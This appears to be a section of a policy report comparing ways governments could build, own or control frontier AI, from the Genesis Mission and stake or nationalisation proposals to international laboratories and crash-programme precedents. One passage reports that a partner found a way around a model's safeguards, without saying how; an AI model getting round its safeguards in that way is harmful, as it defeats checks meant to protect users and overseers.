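The Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order on 24 November 2025, is the US programme that most openly invites comparison with the Manhattan Project. The order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), calls for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition" to the bomb project, but it sets up a computing platform for scientists. The Department of Energy (2025), which runs the programme, says it aims to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade. That would require growth of about 7 per cent a year in a quantity that has no agreed measure.

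The platform is to combine the department's supercomputers and commercial cloud computing with federal scientific data, AI agents that can plan and run experiments, and robotic laboratories. The order gave the department 60 days to list at least 20 scientific challenges, 90 days to identify the available computers, and 270 days to try to show the platform working on one challenge. The last of these deadlines passed in August 2026. The government owns the platform and vets its users, who can come from universities and companies as well as federal laboratories. Trump needed no new law to set up the platform, but the order makes the work subject to available appropriations, so Congress decides how large it becomes.

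Companies joined through the Genesis Mission Consortium. In July 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) listed its members as all 17 of the department's national laboratories, five nuclear-weapons plants and sites, and 41 companies, non-profits and philanthropic organisations. Partners had promised more than $800 million in direct funding, computing credits and access to existing AI models, so the department cannot spend all of it as it likes.

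Japan became the first foreign partner in June. Each country plans to contribute $500 million over five years, if their legislatures provide the money. According to the Department of Energy's *United States and Japan Announce Historic $1 Billion Partnership* (2026), eleven joint teams will work on subjects such as fusion, quantum computing and automated laboratories, with access to Japan's Fugaku supercomputer and American machines.

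The department chose its first 278 projects on 22 July from about 5,000 applications. MeriTalk, which covers government technology, reported that universities lead 168 of them, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and non-profits four. The largest is a three-year, $60 million project to make nuclear plants faster to build and cheaper to run. On 8 October the department added 12 larger "Phase II" awards worth $159 million, about $13 million each, and six smaller ones. One team will build a computer replica of an experimental fusion machine, and another will expand a database of RNA structures fivefold so that AI models can train on it. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) gives the first-year total as 297 projects, one more than the sum of these figures.

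In the July announcements, the Energy Department offered $293 million in its call for research projects. Stan (2026) reported in *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* that the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion to the mission. The $5 billion makes more sense as a total for many agencies and activities, including the call. Stan's summary describes it as funding the 278 projects, but that would average about $18 million each, whereas the $293 million averages about $1 million. The call, all the partners' promises and the American half of the Japan plan add up to only about $1.6 billion. Most of the $5 billion must therefore be other federal spending, which can include work the agencies would have paid for anyway.

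The order calls for "domain-specific foundation models", large models trained for particular sciences, and the partners supply access to general models they have already built. It does not require a frontier model, but it does call for computers capable of large-scale training, which a later government could use to train one. The $5 billion involved, however, is less than 1 per cent of the roughly $700 billion that financiers planned to invest in AI in 2026, according to Bloomberg figures cited in Jacobin's *The Case for Nationalizing Artificial Intelligence*. In its first year Genesis has organised partners and handed out grants quickly, mostly by combining outsourced provision with networked collaboration. The project selections do not yet show whether it speeds up science.

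### Owning shares in the companies

A government can also buy or demand a stake in a company that already has a frontier model. How much of the profit the public receives is then a separate question from how many decisions the government can make or block.

Senator Bernie Sanders's American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would impose a one-time 50 per cent tax, payable in shares, on companies with at least $200 million in annual AI sales. AP's *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership of AI* (2026) reported that a commission of seven, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would use the voting shares to block decisions that hurt Americans. Sanders expects the fund to be worth almost $7 trillion and to pay out 5 per cent a year, which is about $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 per person.

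The $7 trillion cannot come mainly from the specialist AI companies. Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March, and Anthropic at $965 billion by the time of the bill. Half of their combined value is about $900 billion, so most of the fund would have to consist of shares in much bigger businesses with AI sales. The fund might also have to sell shares to make the annual payments, because OpenAI and Anthropic both lose money and have no profits to distribute. Sanders told AP that the public would not lose money even if the AI bubble burst. The public would not have paid for the shares, but the annual payments would shrink with their value.

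Half the votes would let the commission stop any decision that needs a majority shareholder vote. But shareholders seldom vote on whether to release a model, so influence over AI development would depend on board seats. Before the bill appeared, PYMNTS's *Bernie Sanders Prepping Bill To Give the Public 50% Stakes* reported that Sanders wanted the government to have equal board representation. With half the seats, the government's directors could block a release, but they would need the vote of at least one company director to order safety research.

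Trump has talked about a smaller stake. In June 2026 he said he would meet 12 to 15 AI executives to discuss "giving back something to the public". In July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had proposed giving the government 5 per cent of the company, worth about $42.6 billion, according to coverage quoted in Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026). If that stake paid out at the same rate as Sanders's fund, each American would receive about $6 a year. TAG24's *Bernie Sanders calls for 50% public stake in AI giants* reported that the administration was split over what to do with any shares. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent preferred savings accounts for children, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a sovereign wealth fund. The same article gave Sanders's bill virtually no chance of passing.

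The US government has already taken both kinds of stake, as Reason's *No One Can Control the Future* (2026) noted while arguing against the Sanders plan. The government converted promised grants into a stake of about 10 per cent in the chip maker Intel, and took a "golden share" in US Steel, which gives it power over some company decisions but no share of the profits.

| Arrangement | Public share of profits | Government control of decisions |
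|---|---|---|
| Golden share in US Steel | None | Can veto certain decisions |
| Stake in Intel | About 10 per cent | Little, because the government agreed to vote with the board on most matters |
| OpenAI's reported offer | 5 per cent | None if the shares carry no votes, and little if they do |
| Sanders's bill | 50 per cent | Can block shareholder decisions, with more influence through the board |
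| Full nationalisation | All, along with the losses | Complete, within the law |

Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, favours stakes that bring in money without control. A government that provides computing, contracts or energy support could ask in return for non-voting shares or for warrants, which are rights to buy shares later at a fixed price. The proceeds could pay for public computing or retraining. India may reportedly take a small stake in Sarvam AI, a company its public programme has supported, which suggests this is possible outside the United States too. In the first two years, a fund holding such stakes might own valuable shares, but it would not give officials a model to use or any say over safety.

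Kalash thinks a stake could also give AI companies some political cover. Techdirt suspects they would be paying Trump to leave them alone. Both could be true, and either way a stake complicates oversight. If ordering a safety delay cut a company's value by $100 billion, a government with a 50 per cent stake would lose $50 billion on paper, while one with a 5 per cent stake would lose $5 billion. Norway's sovereign wealth fund, which Sanders cites with approval, holds no more than 10 per cent of any listed company.

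### Taking the companies over

Under full nationalisation, the state would own the weights, the computers and the business, and decide who could use them. It is the only national form that could give a government a frontier model on the first day. Still having one two years later would depend on keeping the researchers, who could resign.

Jacobin argues that if taxpayers have to rescue AI companies in a financial crash, they should get the companies in return. This would be legally the easiest kind of takeover, because a bankrupt firm has little choice but to accept the terms. In the crisis of 2008 and 2009, the US government acquired about 80 per cent of the insurer AIG and 61 per cent of General Motors through rescues, and later sold its shares. The Casar and Waters resolution against bailouts would prevent such a takeover. A rescue would also leave the state with the debts of an industry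 that had just failed.

Spencer Ackerman, a national-security journalist, wants to nationalise the AI companies without waiting for a crash. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, published on 30 October 2026, he argued that a few owners he considers untrustworthy should not hold a weapon of mass destruction. Some readers took this for a bailout plan. Three days later, in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), he explained that he wanted to use the Defense Production Act to seize the companies and pay their owners nothing. Ackerman is also alarmed by how closely AI companies work with the security services, but nationalisation would give the technology to the same government that runs those services.

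Some people who talk about state control don't want the state to own companies. Italy's Five Star Movement has called for "state-run" AI to free public institutions from the influence of Big Tech. Il Foglio's *Governments are no longer Big Tech’s worst nightmare* (2026) objects that private Italian or European companies could also keep data under Italian control. It also reports the more cynical view of Alex Karp, head of the software company Palantir, that AI companies welcome government involvement because it could shield them from copyright claims and financial trouble.

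### What US law can compel

The Defense Production Act of 1950 would not do what Ackerman wants. It allows the president to make companies fill defence orders before others, to allocate scarce materials and services, and to demand information. The company stays privately owned, and the government pays for what it orders. President Biden used the act in October 2023 to make developers report their largest training runs and the results of safety tests, but Trump revoked that order in January 2025. A priority order for an existing AI service would fit the law's purpose fairly well. It is much less clear that the government could use one to make a developer build a version of its model that it does not already offer.

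A rarely mentioned section of the Military Selective Service Act goes further, allowing the president to take possession of a company's plant and run it, with fair compensation, if the company refuses a compulsory order for the armed forces. The section was written for factories producing goods, and applying it to model weights would invite a lawsuit. Without authority from Congress, the president would have a weak legal case, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1952 that President Truman had no power to seize steel mills during the Korean War.

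Congress could pass a nationalisation law, but the Fifth Amendment requires just compensation when the government takes private property. At the valuations above, OpenAI and Anthropic alone would cost about $1.8 trillion. Sanders calls his transfer of shares a tax, which does not require compensation, but the companies would almost certainly ask the courts to treat it as a taking.

In its 2026 dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk. Reason's *How to Make Sure AI Doesn't Spy on Us* (2026) reported that the label would have made firms such as Amazon, Google and Nvidia cut their business ties with Anthropic. The threat of losing such partners can put great pressure on a developer to accept the government's terms. But if the developer still refuses, the label leaves the government without the model it wanted.

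## Choosing an international form: a shared laboratory or a consortium of states

The US government can at least pressure an American AI developer. Most other governments have no frontier developer at home and little influence over those abroad. They saw the possible consequences in an American order of June 2026.

On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to Claude Fable 5, which the company had released three days earlier, and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered foreigners living in the United States and the company's own foreign employees, so Anthropic disabled both models for every customer. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026)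 called the order the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) reported that a trusted partner, which CNN identified as Amazon, had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, so the reason for the controls had little to do with allies. Anthropic thought the flaw was minor. After two and a half weeks of talks, the department lifted the controls, and Fable 5 began to return on 1 July. Ghaffary and Eastland reported in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that Anthropic had agreed to work with officials on "protocols and standards" for future models.

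The immediate harm to US allies seems to have been small. Their users lost Fable 5 for about 19 days, as Americans did, and few can have come to depend on a three-day-old model. Older Claude models kept working. The lasting effects are more worrying for allies. News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026) reported that Mythos 5 came back only for vetted American organisations. At the administration's request, OpenAI also initially limited its next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to partners the administration had approved. *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* (2026), from the Estonian technology site am.ee, reported that Kanishka Narayan, Britain's minister for AI, said the suspension had affected British customers and raised the question of technological sovereignty. He pointed to his government's £1.1 billion investment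 in AI chips.

In *The Moonshot*, Leicht (2026) described the allies as collateral damage. In his view, nobody in Washington had set out to cut them off or seriously considered the effect on them.

### What states could gain by building together

Countries may build a model jointly to share its cost as well as to secure access. Suppose a model costs €30 billion and ten countries each value it at €5 billion. None would pay for it alone, but if they split the cost equally, each pays €3 billion for a net gain of €2 billion. If the laboratory then publishes the weights, a country that stayed out gets the €5 billion benefit without paying, so every country has a reason to let the others pay. Reserving the best models for members removes that incentive, but it turns a public good into a club good, excluding countries that cannot afford the fee. Those countries are often the ones without a developer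 of their own.

A joint laboratory could also reduce racing, though only among the countries and companies that join it. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said at Davos in January 2026 that he had long hoped the last steps towards AGI would take place in an international equivalent of CERN, with philosophers and economists alongside engineers. He added that action by one company, one country or even the whole West would do little good without worldwide agreement on at least minimum standards, and that such cooperation was difficult at the moment. A new laboratory that competes with American and Chinese developers would probably not slow them, and might give them another rival to worry about.

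Shared safety work needs less agreement. In a 2024 essay, Chatham House, the London foreign-policy institute, said a joint body could supply tests of how robust models are, auditing tools, and datasets for finding harmful bias. It could also negotiate access to several companies' models and compare them, which no single company can do. The legal immunities of an intergovernmental organisation would give it some protection from political pressure. None of this requires the body to train a frontier model, and some supporters would prefer that it did only safety research. But it would then depend on companies for access to their models, and Chatham House doubted that their voluntary promises would mean much without regulation.

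### The European blueprint

Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues (2025) wrote the most detailed plan, *Building CERN for AI*, for the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations after European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen called for a CERN-like institution. They estimate that it would cost €30–35 billion over the first three years.

The laboratory would develop the science of trustworthy general-purpose AI and speed up useful applications. At least a quarter of its computing and staff spending would go to basic research, such as working out what happens inside a model. The rest would pay for large models, for applications such as managing power grids, and for hardware. The planners expect most projects to fail and would be content if a tenth met their goals. They want an institution that could eventually advance the frontier, even if it doesn't at first.

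Article 187 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets the EU create a joint undertaking, a body with its own legal identity that carries out research with outside partners. Lawyers compared six existing models for the think tank and found the joint undertaking the best fit because it can take private money, sell products and set its own pay. It can also be created quickly. EuroHPC, the joint undertaking that runs Europe's shared supercomputers, started work ten months after the Commission proposed it, whereas a new treaty organisation usually takes years. But the quick start did not give EuroHPC much capacity. It imposed restrictive hiring rules on itself, and EU auditors found that it had only 36 staff in 2023.

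The founding members would be EU and neighbouring states, Britain, Switzerland and Canada. Full members would pay more, vote, and see the most sensitive work, while partial members would get cloud products and basic research. The members could suspend or expel a state that passed technology to outsiders. The non-EU founders might see this arrangement as unequal, because the regulation that creates a joint undertaking comes from the EU's Council, where they have no vote.

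A board of political representatives, one per country, would appoint the executive director and approve major decisions about scaling up or releasing models. Votes would depend partly on how much each country pays, and major decisions would need a supermajority. Petropoulos and colleagues leave the voting formula open. Suppose there are ten members, with half the votes shared equally and half allocated in proportion to contributions. A country that pays 40 per cent of the budget gets 5 + 20 = 25 per cent of the votes, and one that pays 20 per cent gets 5 + 10 = 15 per cent. If decisions need two-thirds of the votes, these two countries together can block any of them. They could use that power to stop a dangerous release or to keep a reckless director in the job.

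Two expert boards would inform the politicians. The Mission Alignment Board would audit the laboratory's main strategic choices, publish some of its findings, and set out in a plan which advances in AI should trigger stricter governance. The Scaling and Deployment Board would help write the safety and security rules, check that staff follow them, and advise on which models to enlarge or release. Petropoulos and colleagues give neither board a veto over releases, and no outside body would formally oversee the political representatives. If the governments ignored a warning about a model, the experts' main recourse would be the published audit findings.

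**Security and release.** Most work would be in a lower security tier, open to university and company teams across Europe. Work that could help an attacker, such as cybersecurity research, would be in an upper tier and almost always be done by in-house teams at a secure site. The laboratory would publish its early models. When later models became too dangerous to publish, the laboratory would license their weights to approved firms. It would keep the weights of still more dangerous models and run those models for customers itself.

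Companies could advise but not vote. Data-centre operators might invest at the start, and other firms could pay for particular projects in return for a share of the patents and other rights. The laboratory would earn money from licences and from renting out spare computing capacity. With the board's approval, it could share profits among members, who would also gain from research projects and computing sites in their countries. Early on, the most valuable benefit would probably be the published models, which non-members would also receive. The free-rider problem would therefore be worst in the first years, when the laboratory most needs governments to commit money.

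### Match, replace or restrain

The European plan would leave private developers alone and perhaps match them later. Other proposals want something quite different from them.

Public AI proposes an "Airbus for AI", named after the European aircraft maker that several governments backed to compete with American firms. Countries such as Canada, Japan, Germany and Spain would each contribute a national laboratory or company. Together they would train base models and sell access through one service. Each country would adapt the models to its own language and run them in local data centres. The company would aim to match the frontier developers and win customers from them. Public AI thinks a CERN for AI would have the wrong incentives, since researchers have little reason to care whether anyone uses the product. Winning customers would be hard. By Public AI's own figures, ChatGPT had about 80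 per cent of the world's consumer chatbot market in July 2025, while Le Chat, from the French company Mistral, had less than 4 per cent even in France. The company would begin with existing open models and try to attract open-source developers, but its planners warn that openness is not a business model.

In late 2024 Miles Brundage, formerly head of policy research at OpenAI, proposed that many countries and companies pool their resources in one civilian project, which could be spread over several sites. This would largely replace the race between companies. Developers that no longer competed would have less reason to skimp on testing, and they could assign scarce security specialists to one system instead of five. But the leading companies, which are mostly American, have the most to lose by merging, so the plan depends on the United States more than any European project does.

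In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), which would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Its members would ban such work everywhere else, permit narrower systems, and share the benefits. The consortium would replace private frontier developers and restrain anyone who tried to take their place. The proposal does not cover how to get governments to adopt the ban, which is the much harder part.

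Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill, of the research group Forethought, suggested in 2025 that an international AGI project could learn from Intelsat, the organisation through which the United States and its allies built a global satellite network from 1964. Intelsat sold a commercial service, which makes it a closer precedent for AI than a physics laboratory. The United States began with 61 per cent of the ownership and votes, but on important questions it needed the support of partners holding another 12.5 per cent, so the partners could block it together but not outvote it. A similar body for AI would have to match or absorb private developers, and it would restrain rivals only if its members agreed not to support any. Its main attraction is that it gives the leading country a reason to join. A small state would get guaranteed access and some influence, though much less influence than in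 a laboratory of equal members.

Leicht describes a sixth version, in which a coalition of democracies spends about $500 billion over four years to reach the frontier. A company led by star researchers would do the work. The governments would own its shares, and each would appoint a senior "czar" to deal with the company.

| Proposal | Likely members | Aim towards private frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
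| European CERN for AI | EU and close partners | Work beside them, perhaps match them later |
| Airbus for AI | Middle powers and their companies | Match |
| Brundage's joint project | Leading developers and many states | Replace, by combining their efforts |
| Multinational AGI consortium | As many states as possible | Replace and restrain |
| Intelsat-style body | The United States and allies | Match or absorb, and restrain only if members agree |
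| $500 billion coalition | EU, Canada and Australia at first | Match, at almost any price |

### What the EU has paid for

The EU has mostly bought computing power. By October 2025 it had selected 19 "AI factories", which give researchers and start-ups time on public supercomputers. The Centre for Future Generations considers them useful but too small and scattered for frontier work, since the rules cap computing investment in any one of them at €400 million. In February 2025 the Commission also announced a €20 billion fund for four much larger "gigafactories", and in April it raised the number to as many as five. These would be data centres, and no single laboratory would decide which models to train in them.

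The nearest thing to a shared research institute is RAISE, a network for using AI in science that the Commission launched in November 2025 with €107 million, about 0.3 per cent of the blueprint's lower cost estimate. In June 2026 Leicht complained that the Commission had repeatedly watered down good ideas, including the gigafactories, until they were no longer ambitious. The EU has shown that it can share computers across borders, but it has not yet tried to put money, staff and decisions in one place, which is the hard part of the blueprint.

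### Purpose, speed and national shares

The members of a joint laboratory may want different things from it. A government worried about catastrophe wants safety research, one with struggling industries wants a product, and one that fears being cut off again wants a model it controls. The Centre for Future Generations tries to satisfy them all by asking for basic science and for economic gains "from day one". These aims will sometimes conflict. If researchers found a serious fault in a model that member states already used in hospitals, a safety institute would publish the finding, while a company with sales targets might prefer to fix the fault quietly first. Chatham House adds that many harms depend on how people use AI, so a laboratory that studies models would miss some of them whatever its aim.

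Multilateral decisions are often slow, and Chatham House notes that CERN's largest particle collider took a decade to build. A computing cluster can grow much faster because engineers can add chips in batches, but deciding how to use it may take longer. The European blueprint leaves daily management to the executive director and gives governments quarterly reports, which should avoid many delays. Yet the political board makes the major decisions about scaling and release, where a few weeks' delay may matter most. The plan for stricter governance helps only if it covers the kind of emergency that arises.

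Governments that contribute money usually want jobs and contracts in return. If a country pays 20 per cent of the cost but gets less of the work, its parliament will ask why. Dividing the work by country is a particular problem in AI, because a large training run works best on one tightly connected cluster. The Centre for Future Generations would spread the less sensitive projects around Europe and keep the rest at a central site. Public AI would avoid permanent national quotas, start with four laboratories instead of twenty, and plan an orderly shutdown in case the company fails. Leicht expects to pay for political support more directly. His budget includes $80 billion for what he calls "bribes", such as electricity subsidies and payments to regions that host data centres.

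Leicht and Public AI disagree most sharply about whether to start small. Public AI thinks ten people could build a first product in three months with about $150,000 of computing. Leicht thinks anything short of the full project would produce a permanently second-rate developer, which would not be worth having. Their cost estimates differ by a factor of more than three million because they describe different products. Public AI's team would build a service on top of an existing open model. This could show whether national laboratories can work together and whether anyone wants the result, but it would not show that the laboratories can train a frontier model.

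### Leaks, and the countries left outside

Weights or methods could leak from every additional site or partner. If each site had an independent 2 per cent chance of a serious leak in a year, ten sites would have about an 18 per cent chance of at least one (1 − 0.98¹⁰). The Airbus plan looks more exposed than the European blueprint because its national companies would all hold and run their own versions of the shared model. Even a body that only tests models may need copies of them, which Chatham House warns could endanger the companies' secrets. Secure central facilities reduce the risk, but they give most members less of the access they joined to get.

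A project without the United States or China would not end the main race, and it would still need American chips. Leicht thinks a government that restricted Fable 5 could easily restrict chip sales to a coalition trying to build its equivalent. He proposes that the coalition threaten to respond to a chip ban by withholding supplies that Nvidia's chips depend on, including the lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. He hopes Nvidia would then lobby on the coalition's behalf. He admits this is very risky, since it would use up much of the coalition's bargaining power on one project.

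Washington could also offer individual members a better deal to leave. Leicht doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably join, because they rely so heavily on American security guarantees. Suppose a country expects to gain €10 billion from the project, and Washington offers it €12 billion in data centres and guaranteed access if it leaves. It will probably leave unless it would forfeit more than €2 billion it has already contributed. Leicht therefore wants members to commit most of their money, staff and computers irrevocably at the start. This would make cautious governments less willing to join.

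Including the United States would solve the chip problem and might attract the leading companies, but Washington would expect a matching share of control. Including China as well would do the most to reduce racing, but the two countries would have to trust each other with a technology that both consider vital to their security. Chatham House thinks founding an international body is harder now than it was just after the Second World War.

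Leicht does not expect governments to find the $500 billion, and he offers the plan partly to show what real independence would cost. He also rejects the cheaper option of staying a few months behind the frontier. He argues that if Washington restricts access to the best models, a follower cannot see what to copy and being second helps little, while if Washington leaves access open, importing the models is cheaper than developing its own.

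The Fable 5 suspension fell between those two cases. Access stopped without warning and returned within three weeks, and customers could use an older Claude model in the meantime. A country can protect itself against such an interruption with a weaker model of its own, provided its hospitals and ministries can switch to it quickly. A weaker model would not help against a rival whose frontier model gave it a decisive military advantage, which is the case Leicht has in mind.

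For most allies, he prefers to manage the dependence by negotiating access and attracting American investment. A contract with Anthropic alone would not have helped in June, because the company had to obey the order. An access agreement would need to bind the US government too. Until a country has one, running a published model on its own computers is the safer fallback, since an order to an American company could not switch it off.

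## Lessons from crash programmes: the Manhattan Project, Apollo and Operation Warp Speed

Aschenbrenner's merged laboratory and Leicht's $500 billion coalition both depend on governments organising a huge technical effort within a few years. The United States has done so at least three times. It built an atomic bomb during the Second World War, landed astronauts on the Moon in 1969, and helped bring Covid-19 vaccines into use before the end of 2020. Advocates of a similar effort for AI cite all three, though the programmes worked in quite different ways.

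### The Manhattan Project

In August 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard drafted a letter, which Albert Einstein signed, warning President Roosevelt that uranium might make an extremely powerful bomb and that Germany could be building one. The government did little until British calculations suggested that a bomb was feasible. The Army Corps of Engineers took over the work in 1942, and the United States tested a bomb in July 1945 and dropped two on Japan the next month.

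The hardest part of the Manhattan Project was obtaining fissile material, whose atoms split and release neutrons that split more atoms. The suitable form of uranium makes up less than 1 per cent of the natural metal and is chemically almost identical to the rest, so separating it is slow. Plutonium also works, but engineers have to make it in reactors. In 1942 nobody knew which approach would succeed in time, so the project pursued several at once, building plants for three ways of separating uranium at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and reactors for making plutonium at Hanford, Washington. If each of four approaches has an independent 50 per cent chance of being ready in time, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 94 per cent.

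The duplication proved useful. No single Oak Ridge plant did all the enrichment, but engineers fed partly enriched uranium from one plant into another. In 1944 scientists discovered that the simplest bomb design would not work with plutonium. While they developed a more difficult design, they still had uranium to fall back on.

General Leslie Groves, an army engineer who had overseen the building of the Pentagon, took charge of the Manhattan Project in September 1942. Within days he arranged to buy uranium ore and the Oak Ridge site, and obtained the highest priority for scarce materials. He answered to the Secretary of War and the Army's chief of staff, and only a small committee supervised policy. Groves relied on industrial contractors to build and run the plants. DuPont took on Hanford, while Union Carbide and a subsidiary of Eastman Kodak each ran a plant at Oak Ridge. The University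 of California managed the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico.

In the Federation of American Scientists' *We Don’t Need Another Manhattan Project*, the historian Alex Wellerstein calculates that Oak Ridge and Hanford took about 80 per cent of the Manhattan Project's money and Los Alamos only 4 per cent. At its peak the project employed roughly 130,000 people, nearly one in every thousand Americans. The Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009) puts the total cost at $2.2 billion, about $22 billion in 2008 prices. An early estimate was $148 million, and Vannevar Bush, Roosevelt's science adviser, quoted $400 million for the expanded project, less than a fifth of the final cost.

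### Apollo

In May 1961, weeks after the Soviet Union put the first person into space, President Kennedy asked Congress to commit to landing a man on the Moon and bringing him back before the decade ended. Apollo officially had five goals, including scientific exploration, but anyone could judge the programme by whether the landing succeeded.

Apollo cost $19.4 billion over 14 budget years, or about $98 billion in 2008 prices, according to the Congressional Research Service. A third of this went on Saturn V rockets. Spending peaked in 1966, three years before the first Moon landing, because NASA had to pay for the rockets and spacecraft in advance.

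NASA had about 36,000 employees in the mid-1960s, while companies and universities had about ten times as many people working under its contracts. Boeing, North American Aviation and Douglas each built a stage of the Saturn V, and Grumman built the lunar lander. NASA's administrator, James Webb, reported to the president. A headquarters office under Webb set the schedule and directed the NASA centres that supervised the contractors. NASA bought most of the hardware from companies, but kept enough engineers to specify it and check what arrived.

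### Operation Warp Speed

The Trump administration launched Operation Warp Speed in May 2020 with about $10 billion, which grew to about $18 billion that autumn. Moncef Slaoui, a former head of vaccines at GlaxoSmithKline, led the scientific side, and General Gustave Perna ran logistics. They answered to the secretaries of health and defence. A leadership chart from that September listed only about 90 people, since companies did most of the research and manufacturing.

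A company normally waits for trial results before making a vaccine in bulk, because a failure would leave it with useless stock. Warp Speed took on much of that risk. It backed six vaccines based on three technologies, and helped several companies manufacture doses while their trials were still running. In July 2020 it agreed to buy 100 million doses from Pfizer for $1.95 billion, payable only if regulators authorised the vaccine. Pfizer and its German partner, BioNTech, had developed the vaccine without Warp Speed money, but the order gave them a guaranteed customer. Moderna received public money for research and trials as well as an advance order.

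Regulators authorised the Pfizer vaccine in December, seven months after Warp Speed began, and Moderna's a week later. The programme also backed a vaccine from Sanofi and GlaxoSmithKline, which were promised up to $2.1 billion but had none ready in time, and one from AstraZeneca that never received American authorisation. The programme also missed its target of 300 million doses by January 2021, when manufacturers had released only about 64 million.

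| | Manhattan Project | Apollo | Operation Warp Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time from launch to first success | About 3 years | 8 years | 7 months |
| Cost at the time | $2.2 billion | $19.4 billion | About $18 billion |
| Share of US GDP in the peak year | 0.4 per cent | 0.4 per cent | Just under 0.1 per cent |
| People | About 130,000 at the peak | About 400,000 at the peak | About 90 leaders, plus the companies' staff |
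| Who led it | An army general | A civilian agency | A vaccine scientist and an army general |
| How it used companies | To build and run government plants | To build equipment to NASA's specifications | To develop and make their own products |

The Manhattan Project and Apollo each cost 0.4 per cent of GDP a year at their peak, but closer to 0.2 per cent a year when averaged over their whole lives. People who want a similar programme for AI often quote the peak figure. *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (Chessen and Martell, 2025) describes it as annual spending and puts today's equivalent at $100 billion.

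### Whether AI meets the conditions for success

Money alone does not explain these results. After the oil crisis of 1973, the US government put $118 billion (in 2008 prices) into energy research over 35 years, more than it had spent on Apollo. Between 1975 and 1980 it spent about $7 billion a year on this research, the same as Apollo's average. Yet the Congressional Research Service reports that most people regard the energy programmes as less successful. The programmes had several goals that sometimes conflicted, and their products had to sell in a market. The Synthetic Fuels Corporation, which supported large energy projects that industry considered too risky, closed in 1986, partly because energy prices had fallen.

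**The crash programmes had goals that people could recognise when they reached them.** Witnesses to the July 1945 test could see that the bomb worked. The US drug regulator announced in advance that it expected Covid-19 vaccines to be at least 50 per cent effective. AI has no accepted equivalent. The think tank CNAS (2025) describes it as a long-term effort across society, without the clear endpoint of a bomb or a Moon landing. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* adds that even a crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, whereas the strategic value of AI grows gradually.

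A government could define an endpoint itself. In the Washington Examiner's *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* (2025), the economist Sebastien Laye proposes aiming for AI that fits ten years of progress in AI research into one. Officials would first have to agree how to measure a year's progress, then wait most of a year to find out whether they had succeeded. Laye was certain that the right coordination could achieve this within a year, but nobody set up the programme, so his prediction is untested. A narrower goal, such as finding a particular kind of flaw in government software, would be easier to recognise when met but would hardly justify a crash programme.

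The Manhattan Project and Apollo began when the science was far enough along to plan on. Physicists had worked out the main principles of fission before the Army took over, and rockets had already carried people into space when Kennedy set his goal. AI researchers have no comparable theory of intelligence. Models improve regularly enough with scale for researchers to plan a larger training run, but not for them to predict when a model will be able to do a particular job. Researchers know still less about making a very capable model reliably safe, so a deadline for capability could easily arrive before the safety work was ready.

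Live Science's *Can Energy Innovation Learn From the Manhattan and Apollo Projects?* quotes researchers who point out that both projects served a single government customer and did not need the public to adopt anything. Warp Speed needed people to accept the vaccine, but the government bought the doses. A secret military AI model would also have one customer, whereas a model for schools, hospitals and businesses would have to suit millions of users who can already choose a commercial product. That makes the civilian model more like the energy programmes the article discusses.

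The Manhattan Project had the money to build plants before scientists knew whether they would work, and Operation Warp Speed had the money to order vaccines before the trials ended. AI developers already raise money on this basis. Financiers planned to invest roughly $700 billion in AI in 2026, about seven times 0.4 per cent of GDP. Crash programmes tend to lose their funding once they succeed. Funding for Manhattan and Apollo fell rapidly after the peak, and Wellerstein's essay for the Federation of American Scientists describes the American nuclear programme languishing until the late 1940s as its plants declined. A public AI model would need new investment every year to keep up with commercial ones.

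Groves had the authority to choose quickly between competing methods because the government controlled the Manhattan Project and no company had an atomic business to protect. AI expertise, by contrast, is already concentrated in companies with commercial interests in the technology. Laye's Washington Examiner article traces nearly all the leading research teams to Google DeepMind or OpenAI. It also describes a workshop at which six professional forecasters and five policy experts doubted that the government could manage AI development as directly as it managed the Cold War projects.

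Of the three programmes, Operation Warp Speed fits the AI industry best, because it left the expertise in the companies and used contracts to influence what they did. But it worked partly because officials knew what they wanted to buy. It also left the companies in control of their products, so it is a poor precedent for a government that wants its own frontier model.

### Chips, power and construction

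The comparison with the Manhattan Project is more convincing if AI is mainly a construction problem. The Army spent most of the project's money on plants, and building a frontier model today also requires chip factories, power stations and data centres. Engineers know how to build these facilities, and officials can tell whether a data centre has power by the promised date, even if they cannot agree on a definition of AGI.

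Chessen and Martell think the United States may find it harder to expand its electricity supply than China will find it to overcome American chip restrictions. They cite Chinese plans for 150 new reactors between 2020 and 2035, and say China is adding generating capacity five times as fast as the United States. A public programme to build power plants and transmission lines would use abilities that governments have already shown, and the electricity would still be useful if AI progress stalled.

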